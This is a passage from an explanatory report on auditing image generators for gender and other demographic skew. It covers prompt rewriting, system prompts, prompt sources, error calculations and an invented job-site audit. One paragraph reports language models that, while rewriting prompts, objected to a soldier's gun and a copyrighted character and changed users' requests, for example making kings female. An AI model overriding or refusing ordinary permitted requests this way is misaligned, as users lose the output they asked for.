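Other audits of DALL·E 3 found the opposite skew. Leppälampi and colleagues' Finnish audit from spring 2024 found about 12.5% women, and Hammad and Sowah cite another that found 29.7% women among medical professionals. The audits covered different occupations, and the interface may also have mattered, since OpenAI said that ChatGPT and the API had different safeguards and could give different results. The name "DALL·E 3" therefore doesn't fully describe what an auditor tested.

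### How rewriting changes the measured share

Suppose that a rewriter specifies a man in a share *m* of its rewrites and a woman in a share *f*, and that the generator always follows. If the other added details have no effect on gender, the share of men becomes

*b*′*(p)* = *m* + (1 − *m* − *f*) × *b(p)*

where *b(p)* is the share without rewriting. Take an invented generator that shows 90% men for "an engineer". If 30% of rewrites specify a man and 30% a woman, the share falls to 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 66%. If 60% specify a man and none a woman, it rises to 96%. If 90% specify a woman and none a man, it falls to 9%, which is about as far from an even split as before but in the other direction.

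Rewriting can also widen the margin of error. Google Cloud's sample response has a different rewrite for each picture. If a product instead makes four pictures from one rewrite that specifies a gender, all four will show that gender. In the extreme case where every rewrite specifies a gender, 200 pictures give only as much information about gender as 50 independent ones, and the margin of error around an even split is about 14 percentage points instead of 7.

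### Does the system prompt cause the skew?

SANA and Qwen-Image had the two highest bias scores in the previous section's CompBias table. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* investigates whether their system prompts are responsible.

The first test compares text embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a prompt. The researchers averaged the embeddings of words such as "man" and "he" to get a male direction **g**<sub>m</sub>, and did the same with female words to get **g**<sub>f</sub>. For an occupation with embedding **o**, the gender association is

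*B(o)* = cos(**g**<sub>m</sub>, **o**) − cos(**g**<sub>f</sub>, **o**)

where the cosine is higher for embeddings that point in more similar directions. The researchers took the absolute value of *B(o)* before averaging over occupations, so male and female associations could not cancel. Removing the system prompt weakened the associations.

For the second test, they had the language model write text from neutral occupation prompts. The text often contained gendered words with the default system prompt, and much less often without it. The request for detail may explain part of this difference, since a long English description of one person usually contains "he" or "she". The researchers call the text a diagnostic probe because the image model does not necessarily receive it.

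The demographics in this text agreed with those in the pictures 64% of the time. Whether 64% is high depends on how often they would agree by chance. If the text and the pictures each showed men for 80% of occupations but were otherwise unrelated, they would agree on gender for 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of occupations. For an attribute with many categories, such as ethnicity, chance agreement could be much lower.

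Even agreement well above chance would show only that the text helps predict the picture. The language model and the image model may both have learned from their training data that mechanics are usually men, in which case the two would agree without either influencing the other. Changing the system prompt and measuring the pictures is a better test of cause. The researchers did this for the 256 bare occupations in their benchmark:

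| Instruction | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| New fairness instruction for each prompt | 0.804 | 0.746 |
| Default system prompt, with the user's prompt rewritten | 0.850 | 0.862 |

The scores use the same scale as the CompBias table, where higher values mean more skew. Removing the system prompt lowered them by only 0.014 and 0.010. Over the whole benchmark, SANA's gender score even rose slightly, from 0.906 to 0.916. System prompts may strongly influence the embeddings, as the paper claims, but little of that influence seems to reach the pictures.

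With a different labelling model, the two generators scored about 0.04 higher than the average of four generators without a language model. The system prompt therefore probably explains only a small part of the gap. The language model itself or the training images could explain the rest, but the experiments do not separate the two. Removing an instruction from a generator trained with it is also not the same as training the generator without it.

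### A new instruction for every prompt

The fourth row of the table shows FairPro, the researchers' own method. Before a picture is made, FairPro has the generator's language model identify stereotypes the user's prompt might trigger and write a new system prompt to avoid them. The system prompt must keep whatever the user specified, so "a male art teacher" remains male, but his age and ethnicity can vary.

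FairPro lowered the scores much more than removing the system prompt did. Most of the benefit disappeared when the language model wrote its instruction without seeing the user's prompt, and the scores were then 0.849 and 0.842. A fixed fairness instruction made both generators slightly worse than the default.

The pictures were still far from balanced. Over the whole benchmark, FairPro reduced SANA's gender score from 0.906 to 0.771. If the score uses the three gender categories the paper mentions, the majority gender's share for a typical prompt fell from roughly 94% to 84%. Age hardly changed on either generator. SANA's pictures also matched the prompts slightly less well, with the similarity score on the bare occupations falling from 0.275 to 0.262.

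### Rewriting the prompt to add diversity

In the last row of the table, rewriting the user's prompt had almost no effect. Rewriting worked much better in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (Peinl, 2025). Versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral rewrote 41 prompts for three open generators (Flux, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and a model based on Stable Diffusion XL), with four pictures per prompt.

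On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the original job prompts gave 39% women and 25% non-white people. After rewriting, the share of women was 44% to 49% and the share of non-white people was 48% to 57%, depending on the language model. The change in the average share of women understates the effect, because some jobs skewed male and others female. With the original prompts, all four pictures showed the same gender for 12 of the 14 jobs. A perfectly balanced generator would produce this result for about two jobs by chance. After rewriting, one gender was still missing for seven jobs with Llama's prompts, two with Mistral's, one with ChatGPT's and none with Claude's.

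How the prompts were rewritten may explain why these results differ from the table. Peinl's language models could write a separate prompt for each of the four pictures, such as two for male doctors and two for female ones. ChatGPT and Claude usually described visible features, while Llama and Mistral often just added the word "diverse", which could turn one person into a group. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, one rewrite turned "A doctor" into "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which specifies diverse settings but not diverse doctors.

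Some rewrites departed from the user's request. Mistral made three of four kings of England female, and ChatGPT specified a female pope. Departures were rare for short, open prompts but common for the detailed ones that Peinl took from CivitAI. The language models objected to a soldier's gun and to a copyrighted character, and one rewrite produced people with birds' heads.

Peinl instructed the language models to look for bias, so these results show what rewriting can achieve when diversity is the goal. A product that rewrites prompts to make pictures more attractive may behave differently. In the CompBias descriptions, for example, a language model often added a gender or an age without being asked.

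### Choosing prompts for a product that rewrites them

Short templates leave the most for a rewriter to fill in, so they work well for finding out what it adds. They are much less informative about the image model, because a skew for "a nurse" may come from either the rewriter or the image model. A long prompt that describes the clothes and the setting leaves less to add, but Peinl's results show that a language model may still change it. An auditor using Imagen would not see those changes if the prompt had 30 words or more.

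Rewriting also weakens the control that templates normally offer, because the rewritten prompts for two jobs may differ in more than the job. Comparing the resulting images still shows how the product responds to a change of job, but not whether the image model itself associates that job with a gender.

Counterfactual prompts can have a similar problem. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique that acted only when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender. Adding "male" to "a firefighter" could therefore both specify a gender and stop the technique from running. If the technique also varied race, an auditor might wrongly conclude that the image model associates male firefighters with a particular race.

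### Auditing a product or its model

An audit of a product measures what its users see, including the effects of any prompt rewriting, while an audit of the underlying image model measures what it does with a known text. A product can look balanced because its rewriter compensates for a skewed model, and the skew may return when another company uses the same model without the rewriter. Peinl left out generators available only through an API because many already have a prompt enhancer, which was sensible for testing the effect of adding one.

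*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* audits two commercial systems as black boxes. GPT Image 1.5 returned 99.2% men for "a human being" but only 27.5% for "someone", while Gemini Flash 2.5 Image returned at least 86% women for all four of its prompts. These results are useful for measuring the two APIs' output, but we can't tell from them whether the image model or an earlier step caused the difference between "someone" and "a human being".

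The study records its interfaces (Google Cloud and Azure), the default settings and the date of the model versions, 28 January 2026. These details matter because the same image model can be reached in several ways. OpenAI's *Image generation* says developers can call the image model directly or go through a language model in a conversation. Earlier messages and pictures in a conversation can affect the result, so an auditor should start a new conversation for every request. Either route may give different pictures from the ChatGPT app.

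Where a product allows it, auditors should run the same prompts with rewriting on and off. For short prompts to Imagen, they can also count how many of the returned rewrites specify each gender, then use the formula above to predict the gender split in the pictures. In the engineer example, the formula predicted 66% men. If 75% of the pictures showed men, the 9-point difference would have to come from the generator not following some rewrites, from other added details such as a hard hat, or from chance. Google Cloud warns that turning the rewriter off may reduce picture quality, so more of the pictures made without rewriting may be unusable.

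Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* states that developers could not disable or customise prompt rewriting for DALL·E 3 on Azure, the company's cloud service. They could read the revised prompt, but it varied between requests even when the original prompt stayed the same. Auditors should therefore save the revised prompt for every image, rather than just one per original prompt. The saved text may still differ from what the image model used. For example, some of Peinl's rewritten prompts exceeded the 77-token limit of the CLIP text encoder, so the encoder cut off the end.

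Saving the rewritten prompts is also valuable because companies withdraw their models. Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 on Azure in March 2026, and OpenAI shut down GPT-image-1 that October. Nobody can now repeat an audit of either service, so if the auditors did not keep the rewritten prompts, it may be impossible to tell how much of the measured bias came from the rewriting.

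## Choosing and combining prompt sources

The best source of prompts depends on what the auditor wants to find out. To choose between two generators, a company needs prompts it can hold constant. A researcher looking for biases that nobody has listed needs a wide range of prompts.

| Source | Coverage | Control | Realism | Cost | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | Limited to subjects on the auditor's lists | High, because two prompts can differ in one word | Low, because few users write such bare sentences | Low to write, but crossing lists multiplies the pictures | High, because the sentence and lists are short and easy to publish |
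| Captions | Broad for scenes that people photograph, poor for imaginary ones | Low, because captions differ in many details at once | Moderate, because they are natural sentences but not requests | Low to collect, higher to filter for stated attributes | High while the collection stays public |
| Real users | Follows the interests of one product's users | Low, because subject and style vary together | High for that product, uncertain for others | High, because logs need permission and privacy checks | Low for private logs, high for public collections |
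| Language model | Potentially very broad, but models repeat themselves | Moderate if auditors fix the subjects, low if the model picks them | Uncertain, because fluent text may not resemble requests | Low to write, higher to check for leaks | High only if auditors save the prompts |
| Automated search | Concentrated on strong skews | Low until auditors retest the finds one change at a time | Varies from ordinary sentences to gibberish | High, because each search needs many trial prompts | Moderate, because others can rerun the finds but a new search may differ |

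### Matching the source to the question

Templates are usually best for comparing two generators, or two versions of one, because both can receive the same simple prompts. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such comparisons carry over to other prompts. It studied 14 pairs of generators, each a slow model and its faster replacement. The main test put 48 everyday objects into four templates and used total variation distance to measure how much the mix of colours changed.

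The replacements ranked in much the same order on short, long, style-heavy, multilingual and real-user prompts, with rank correlations of at least 0.87. The size of the differences varied more, with a gap between replacements with large and small shifts of 0.173 on short prompts, 0.125 on real users' prompts and 0.103 on long ones. A template comparison can therefore identify which replacement causes the largest shift, but it is a poor guide to how large a shift users will see. This evidence is mainly about colour, but a smaller test with 32 occupations found that one replacement, Turbo, increased gender skew while two others had no detectable effect.

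Comparisons of this kind also need a correction for chance, because even two identical generators would appear to differ if an auditor compared finite samples from them. For one of the fastest versions of Stable Diffusion XL, the raw colour distance was 0.204, but Yin and colleagues attributed about 0.15 of it to random variation, even with 64 pictures per prompt.

To estimate what users of a product see, auditors need to take a random sample of its recent requests and send them through the interface users have. A company may refuse to share the requests but agree to count how many concern nurses, mechanics and so on. Auditors can then use those counts to weight prompts they write themselves.

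An audit that aims to find unlisted biases needs a wide range of prompts. Captions and LLM-written scenes include subjects that the auditor would not have listed, and the auditor can then search similar prompts for stronger skews. The auditor can leave controlled comparisons until there is a specific bias to test.

Audits of debiased models need the most varied prompts, because developers have usually tuned or tested these models on some of the obvious ones. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) reports results on new templates as well as the one from its main experiments. This tests the method on new wording but not on new subjects. *LightFair* (2025) used prompts less like its training prompts, taking 16 at random from DiffusionDB and generating six pictures for each. The debiased pictures looked almost identical to the originals, which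 suggests that the method did not damage unrelated content but doesn't show that it reduces bias on real users' prompts.

Results from Dai and colleagues show that a test can overstate how well a debiasing method works if it covers only stereotypes the developers already knew about. They tried rewriting neutral prompts and adjusting their text embeddings on Qwen-Image, then scored the images for both low stereotyping and faithfulness to the prompt. When the methods were given the stereotype that each prompt might evoke, the best one raised the score from 27.4 to 36.9. When they had to retrieve it from a collection of stereotypes, the largest gain was 2.9 points. When the matching entry was removed from the collection, every method scored worse than no debiasing.

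### How many prompts, and how many pictures of each?

An auditor who can make 1,000 pictures could make 100 for each of ten prompts or ten for each of 100 prompts. Suppose the auditor draws *P* prompts at random from a large population and makes *N* pictures for each. The true share of men for prompt *p*, *b(p)*, varies across prompts with mean *m* and variance *t*.

The choice of prompts contributes *t/P* to the variance of the audit's average. Chance variation between pictures of the same prompt adds more. For a single picture, this variance is *b(p)* × (1 − *b(p)*). Since the average of *b(p)*² is *m*² + *t*, the average of this expression is *m* − *m*² − *t*, or *m*(1 − *m*) − *t*. Averaging over *PN* pictures divides it by *PN*, so the total is

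Variance = *t/P* + (*m*(1 − *m*) − *t*) / (*PN*)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the general form of this result for tests of language models, with questions in place of prompts.

If half of the prompts give 20% men and half give 80%, then *m* = 0.5 and *t* = 0.09. With ten prompts and 100 pictures for each, the variance is 0.09/10 + 0.16/1,000 = 0.00916, and the standard error is its square root, about 0.096. With 100 prompts and ten pictures for each, the variance is 0.09/100 + 0.16/1,000 = 0.00106, and the standard error is about 0.033.

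| Design | Standard error of the overall average | Standard error for one prompt at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts, 100 pictures each | 0.096 | 0.05 |
| 100 prompts, 10 pictures each | 0.033 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 prompts, 1 picture each | 0.016 | 0.50 |

The 95% margin of error for the overall average is therefore about 19 percentage points with ten prompts and 6 with 100. More pictures from the same ten prompts would hardly help, since the standard error would still be 0.095 with an unlimited number of pictures. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) similarly finds that, for language models, one response to each of as many prompts as possible gives the most precise average if new prompts cost nothing.

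For a claim about one prompt, making more pictures from that prompt is more useful than adding other prompts. If a prompt is truly balanced, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points with ten pictures and 10 with 100. Girrbach and colleagues made 200 pictures per prompt, which suits claims about particular activities.

The average distance from 50% also needs many pictures per prompt, because chance inflates it when there are few. With one picture per prompt, the distance is always 50 points. So although that design measures the overall average best, it cannot reveal opposite skews that cancel out across prompts.

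A common mistake is to treat all 1,000 pictures as independent. This gives a standard error of 0.016 for all three designs, which is six times too small for the design with ten prompts. Survey researchers express the loss of precision as a design effect, 1 + ρ(*N* − 1), where ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. Here ρ = *t* / (*m*(1 − *m*)) = 0.36, so 1,000 pictures are worth only about 27 independent ones if they come from ten prompts, and about 236 if they come from 100.

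Auditors can avoid the mistake without knowing *t* by calculating the share of men for each prompt, taking the standard deviation of those shares and dividing it by √*P*. This method works poorly with very few prompts. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for related methods.

Comparing two generators takes fewer prompts if both receive the same ones, because they tend to be skewed on the same subjects. Suppose the true shares for the two generators have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts. With ten prompts and 100 pictures per prompt, the standard error of the difference is 0.135 if each generator gets its own random prompts, but 0.046 if they share them. Miller recommends this paired comparison for language models too.

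### What the prompts are a sample of

The formula assumes that the auditor sampled the prompts from a defined population. By default, neither templates nor LLM-written prompts meet this condition. An auditor who picks 20 familiar jobs has not sampled from all jobs, and a language model asked for 100 scenes returns the ones it tends to generate. The formula still produces a standard error, but that standard error doesn't describe how far the result might be from the average for all jobs or all scenes.

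Psychologists encountered this problem long ago with word lists. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) describes a thought experiment in which two researchers compare nouns with verbs on a language task. Each selects some words, tests people on them and finds a statistically significant difference, but the two differences are in opposite directions. Their statistical tests accounted for the variation that comes from sampling different people but not for the variation that comes from choosing different words.

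The margin of error therefore depends on what the auditor wants to generalise to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. For a fixed set of prompts, the term *t/P* disappears, so the standard error in the ten-prompt example falls from 0.096 to 0.013. With the same pictures, the margin of error is about 2.5 points for those ten prompts and 19 points for the population they came from.

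The simplest case is an audit that uses a complete list, such as all 575 official US occupations. The choice of occupations then adds no sampling error, as long as the audit's conclusion is about that list. If auditors draw 100 of the 575, the correction in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) multiplies the between-prompt term by 1 − 100/575, or about 0.83.

Auditors can use a language model to generate a large pool of prompts, remove leaks and duplicates, and sample from the rest. The sample then represents only what that model writes under those instructions. A sample from a product's log is closer to what most people want to know about, but prompts from the same user are related, so auditors should treat each user's prompts as a group when they calculate the error.

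Prompts are only one source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends the formula to cover prompt wording, repeated answers and the model that judges them. On a safety benchmark for language models, differences between three judges accounted for 44% of the variance, and their disagreement about particular items accounted for another 17%. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. On a multiple-choice test with an answer key, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance.

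These proportions won't carry over to image generators, but Messing's remedy still applies: a small pilot that varies every factor can show where a larger budget would help. In an image audit, the labelling model takes the place of the judge, so the pilot should include at least two labelling models.

The pilot's wordings also need to vary as much as those in the full audit. In Yin and colleagues' data, 18% of the variation was between objects and 3% between templates, which suggests adding objects before templates, although their templates barely differed (for example, "a photo of a car" and "a realistic photo of a car"). Dai and colleagues found much larger changes when they put the same subject in a full scene.

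### An invented audit that combines the sources

Suppose a job-search website lets employers generate a picture for each advert. The owners plan to replace the image generator and want to know whether the new one is less skewed and what employers will see. An auditor could answer both questions with four layers of prompts.

**Template core.** The auditor divides an official list of occupations into care, trades and office work, then draws 20 at random from each group. Each generator receives the prompt "a photo of a person working as [occupation]" and makes 100 pictures per occupation. The auditor uses this layer to compare the generators and can repeat it with later versions.

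**Written contexts.** A language model proposes everyday settings, such as "during a coffee break" or "arriving at work on a rainy morning". People remove any that hint at gender, and the auditor combines the ten best with all 60 occupations. This gives 600 prompts, each used to generate ten pictures. Comparing the results with the core shows which skews appear only when the prompt gives no setting.

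The website supplies a random sample of 1,000 user requests from the past month. Two people sort them by type of work and mark those that state or imply a gender. Suppose 600 are gender-neutral, and 50% of these concern care, 10% trades and 40% office work. These percentages become the usage weights.

For the new generator, the invented results are:

| Type of work | Weight in the core | Usage weight | Men, templates | Men, written contexts |
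|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 33.3% | 50% | 10% | 15% |
| Trades | 33.3% | 10% | 95% | 90% |
| Office | 33.3% | 40% | 70% | 60% |
| Average, equal weights | | | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Average, usage weights | | | 42.5% | 40.5% |

If *u(g)* is the usage weight of group *g* and *b(g)* its share of men, the reweighted average is Σ *u(g)* × *b(g)*. For the templates, this is 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 95 + 0.4 × 70 = 42.5%. The generator shows more men than women when each type of work counts equally, but more women than men on this website, where care adverts are common. Neither average shows how few men appear in care or how few women appear in trades, so the auditor should also publish the rows, and preferably the share for every occupation.

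Pooling the two layers would combine results that answer different questions. Each layer here has 6,000 pictures, so the pooled figure would be halfway between the two layers' figures. An auditor who doubled the number of pictures in the written contexts would change the pooled figure without learning anything new about the generator.

Reweighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise. If occupations vary equally within each group, the 60 reweighted occupations give about the same precision as 48 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also assumes that the auditor's prompts for each type of work resemble the employers'. To test this, the auditor can run the 600 neutral requests through the live product, generating one picture for each and saving any rewritten prompts. This gives a margin of error of about 4 points. If these pictures showed 50% men, the reweighted 40.5% would be a poor estimate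 of what employers see, perhaps because employers' wording affects the pictures or because the three groups are too broad.

Running the requests directly gives the better estimate for neutral requests in that month. The weights are still useful because the auditor can update them as demand changes and a company can publish them without exposing anyone's prompts. Requests that state a gender need a separate result.

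**Search.** In the last layer, the auditor searches for strong skews that the other three missed. If a search finds that "an office manager checking the budget late at night" gives 95% men, the auditor first retests the prompt with new pictures. Dai and colleagues retested 300 prompt sets chosen for leaning towards a stereotype, and found that 87% leaned that way in the original pictures and 61% in new ones.

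If the skew persists, the auditor makes minimal pairs by changing one detail of the prompt at a time. One variant drops "late at night", and another replaces "the budget" with "the guest list". The results belong in a separate list, not in the average, along with the number of prompts tried in the search.

The auditor should also request each attribute explicitly, to check that the generator can draw it and the labelling model can recognise it. Dai and colleagues found that such requests often fail for socioeconomic status, disability, sexual orientation and nationality. For these attributes, requests for the stereotype and its opposite both succeeded in at most 12% of cases. Low measured bias on these attributes is therefore not evidence that the generator avoids the stereotype.

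### How people use suggested prompts

An auditor can also work interactively, looking at pictures and deciding what to try next. *Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this. It suggests new prompts and criteria (features to check in the pictures, such as whether a doctor wears a stethoscope). The researchers asked 24 people, mostly students, to audit Stable Diffusion XL for 15 minutes with each of three versions of the tool.

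In the two versions with AI suggestions, AI wrote 87% and 78% of the criteria that participants used, but only 62% and 51% of the prompts. Huang and colleagues conclude that participants wanted more control over the prompts. The figures fit that explanation, but they cover only what participants used, not how many suggestions they rejected.

Participants also kept their prompts similar, with an average similarity of 0.904 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers think they did this deliberately to make comparison easier. The set-up probably also kept prompts similar, because everyone had to stay on the topic of an assigned prompt and the tool's suggestions replaced only words or phrases. Even so, two participants complained that the suggested prompts changed the pictures too much to compare them. Suggestions that change one detail at a time would better suit how these participants worked.

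The suggestions led people to try more prompts and criteria, but they bookmarked fewer findings per prompt, 0.8 with the full tool against 1.2 with the basic version. Participants always used the basic version first, so they may have had less left to notice when they reached the full tool. One expert said that starting with the AI guidance would have made him miss what he found by examining the pictures himself. Looking at some pictures before asking for suggestions therefore seems sensible in exploratory audits.

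Many participants noticed mistakes in the automatic labels, but only about half tried to correct them. If an audit depends on people to catch such mistakes, it should require them to check a random sample of the labels.

### What to publish

Auditors should publish the exact prompts and the weight each one has in every average. For LLM-written prompts, they should also publish the instructions, the language model's version and the settings. If they used a search to find prompts, they should also report the starting prompts, the scoring rule and the number of attempts.

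For the generator, the record should include the version, interface, date, image settings, any rewritten prompts and, where available, random seeds. It should include the same details for the labelling model, along with the wording of the questions put to it. Dai and colleagues recommend using labelling models from two different families and reporting how often they agree. Their two models agreed on 77% of pictures, and one returned "neither" far more often than the other.

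Auditors should record what their filters remove from both the prompts and the pictures. For each prompt, they should report how many pictures they requested, received and discarded, with the reasons. Refusals can be common. In Dai and colleagues' test, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21% of neutral requests overall and 44% of those about race, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused 0.3%. Averaging over all the pictures each generator returned would compare the two on different prompts, so auditors should compare them on the prompts for which both returned pictures and report refusals separately.

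*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results item by item across AI evaluation. In a bias audit, this means publishing the number of men, women and unclear cases for every prompt. Readers who disagree with the weights can then recalculate the average without generating new images.

Some prompts have to stay private, such as employers' requests or a set held back to test future models. Auditors can still publish how they sampled and filtered these prompts, how many there were, and what share concerned each type of work. Without those shares, nobody outside the company can tell whether a change in the main result came from a change in the generator or in what employers asked for.
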